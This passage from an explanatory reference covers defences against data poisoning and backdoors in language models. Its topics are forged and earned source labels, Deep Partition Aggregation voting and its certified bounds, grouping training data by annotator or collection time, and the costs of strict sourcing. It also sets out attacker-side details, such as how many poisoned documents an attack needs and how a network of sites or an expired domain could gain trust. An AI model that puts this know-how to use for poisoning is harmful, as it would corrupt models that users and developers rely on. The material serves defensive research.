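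A plain warning is not enough to stop a model from learning a falsehood. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on false documents that began with a notice that they were synthetic and meant to mislead. The models could recognise the documents as false when asked, but training on them still strengthened the false belief. The notices weakened the effect only for the most outlandish claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found a similar weakness outside training. No model it tested could fully ignore an unreliable source in the prompt, even when instructed to.

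### Earned and forged labels

An adversary can earn a good label by being right most of the time. When the tags in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment were correct 95% of the time, the model absorbed false definitions with the good tag better than true definitions with the bad one. A source with 250 false documents would need 4,750 accurate ones for a 95% record. That takes little effort for someone who copies news articles automatically, but a lot for an annotator who writes every answer by hand.

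The adversary may not need to be accurate, because "reliable" in this experiment meant only that a source agreed with the rest of the data. Websites in a network could all look reliable by repeating each other's claims. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories could mislead a model in the same way. In one of their tests, the model learned definitions with a completely new tag better than those with the proven one. They could not explain this result, but it suggests that a new source might not need a record of reliability to influence the model.

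How easily a label can be forged depends on who assigns it. If the developer takes the label from the crawl record, a page's author cannot choose it. But a domain label puts a newspaper's name on its readers' comments, and it puts the former owner's name on whatever the buyer of an expired domain publishes there. A label based on the source grade, with separate grades for articles and comments, would avoid the problem with comments. The developer should also mark labels with a symbol that ordinary text cannot produce, so that nobody can write a convincing label into a page.

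Labels might still help limit the effects of poisoned data. Nief and colleagues found that a hidden preference appeared mainly under the system prompt used in training. If a low-trust label worked similarly, poisoned behaviour might appear mainly when the label is present, and the developer could leave the label out when the model is in use. This is speculative, and it would fail if low-trust text also appeared in the unlabelled last 10% of pretraining. A user could also type the label and bring the behaviour back, unless the developer blocked the label.

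### Letting separate models vote

The measures so far make poisoning harder but don't guarantee protection. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee for classifiers, which choose one answer from a fixed list. A hash of each training item assigns it to one of k groups. The developer trains one model on each group and uses the answer that the most models choose.

An added or removed item changes one group, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the leading answer to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by two. With n₁ votes for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, the answer is therefore safe against this many changes, rounded down:

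changes tolerated = (n₁ − n₂) / 2

If ties go to the runner-up, the lead must first be reduced by one. Replacing an item counts as two changes, because it removes one item and adds another.

Suppose 100 models vote on what to do with a router's firewall. Seventy choose "keep it on", 20 choose "ask your provider" and 10 choose "switch it off". The lead is 50 votes, so the answer is safe against 25 poisoned items, or 24 if ties go to the runner-up. This holds whatever the items contain. Wang and Feizi (2023) note in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee also covers backdoors, because a model whose group contains no poison has never learned the trigger.

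Even a unanimous vote tolerates no more than k/2 changes, so strong guarantees need many models, each trained on less data. Levine and Feizi's results on two image datasets show the trade-off. The last column gives the largest number of changes for which the method could still guarantee a correct answer on half of the test images.

| Dataset | What the attacker can do | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes tolerated |
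|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Add or remove images | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | Add or remove images | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs | Add or remove images | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Add or remove images | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

On the harder photographs, going from 50 models to 250 weakened the guarantee, because the models became too inaccurate to agree. The guarantee was much stronger when the attacker could change only labels, because every model could learn from all the images and the method had to divide only the labels. The same idea might work for ratings if the developer supplies both the prompts and the answers.

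### Why this does not scale to a large language model

To tolerate 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need just over 500 models that all agree. Splitting a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 500 models gives each one 20 billion tokens, which is enough for one billion parameters at the standard 20 tokens per parameter. A vote among 500 models this small is unlikely to match the ability of the one frontier model they would replace.

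*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) lists the other drawbacks as having to train, store and query possibly thousands of models. Training may be the smallest of these problems. Wang and Feizi shrank each model to suit its smaller share of the data, and training 16 of them took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for a single large one. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14, and a language model would have a similar slowdown on every token.

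*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) reduces this drawback by dividing only the fine-tuning data. Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 different examples of calling software tools. In the median test case, an adversary would have needed to poison at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a wrong tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. A response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, although running the copies in parallel would remove most of the delay.

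All 500 copies shared the same pretrained model, so a backdoor from pretraining could affect every vote, and the guarantee does not cover it. The method therefore suits vendor data better than web data.

Ghitu and Wicker also distinguish changing an answer from forcing a particular harmful one. In the firewall vote, 26 changed votes are enough to make "ask your provider" win outright, but "switch it off" needs 31. A developer who cares only about the dangerous answer can therefore claim a stronger guarantee.

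Voting may also help where the guarantee no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, which would put poison in practically every group. The attack succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% of the time against 20 voting models. An adversary who knew about the vote might succeed more often.

### Grouping by source

Levine and Feizi's argument still holds if the developer groups items by author instead of by a hash of their content. The guarantee then depends on the number of compromised authors, however many items each one wrote. In the vendor's batch of 5,000 answers by 50 annotators, one hostile annotator's 100 answers would reach about 43 of 50 groups under ordinary hashing, too many for any guarantee. With one group per annotator, they would reach only one group, and it would take more than 24 hostile annotators to overturn a unanimous vote.

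This application to annotators is this reference's own proposal and has not been tested. Models trained on data from annotators with different specialities would agree less often, which would weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on accurate records of who wrote what, since one person with ten accounts would control ten votes.

Wang and Feizi mention a published variant, Temporal Aggregation, that groups data by when it was collected. It guarantees protection against attacks that start late enough or are short enough. Collection time is convenient for grouping because the developer can record it without trusting the data's author.

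Other variants improve the vote itself. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) gives each item to several models in a planned pattern. Another method holds a run-off between the leading answers. In one of Ghitu and Wicker's tests, a run-off raised the share of prompts whose first token was safe against nine changes, from 9.6% to 42.4%. Further gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition methods are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the paper's conjecture is right and the models learn as efficiently as possible from the data.

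### The costs of strictness

Excluding every source that strangers can write to would remove most of what models learn from. Even many web pages without comments would be excluded, because a developer often cannot tell who controls them. The loss would be uneven, because some subjects, such as repairing old equipment, may be covered mainly on forums.

Languages with little text are harmed most by losing good text and are also the most exposed to poisoning. Graf and colleagues point out that an adversary can more easily saturate the available text in such a language. Automatic defences may not resolve this conflict, because many of them treat unusual items as suspect, and good text in a rare language is unusual in a mostly English corpus. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found the opposite problem: methods that try to improve a model's performance on under-represented groups struggled to tell legitimate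 examples from poisoned ones. Such methods could end up giving poison extra weight.

One advantage of a small language is that people can read a much larger share of its text. Reading 200,000 documents at a minute each would take one person about two years of full-time work. Readers would miss a well-disguised trigger, but they could catch crude propaganda and keep text that an English-trained filter would reject.

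Strict rules also make a developer dependent on a few suppliers, which has some benefit against backdoors. If each vendor independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 5% with one vendor and about 40% with ten. Each of ten vendors would supply a smaller share of the data, but a tenth of a large order can still contain the 100 examples that an attack needs.

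A developer that relies on a single supplier also has no other answers to compare with the supplier's, and cannot easily stop buying after an incident. If several developers use the same vendor, as Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did with Mercor, one compromise can reach all of them. Licensed archives and expert annotators are also expensive, so strict rules would be hardest on open and academic projects, many of which depend on Common Crawl because it is free.
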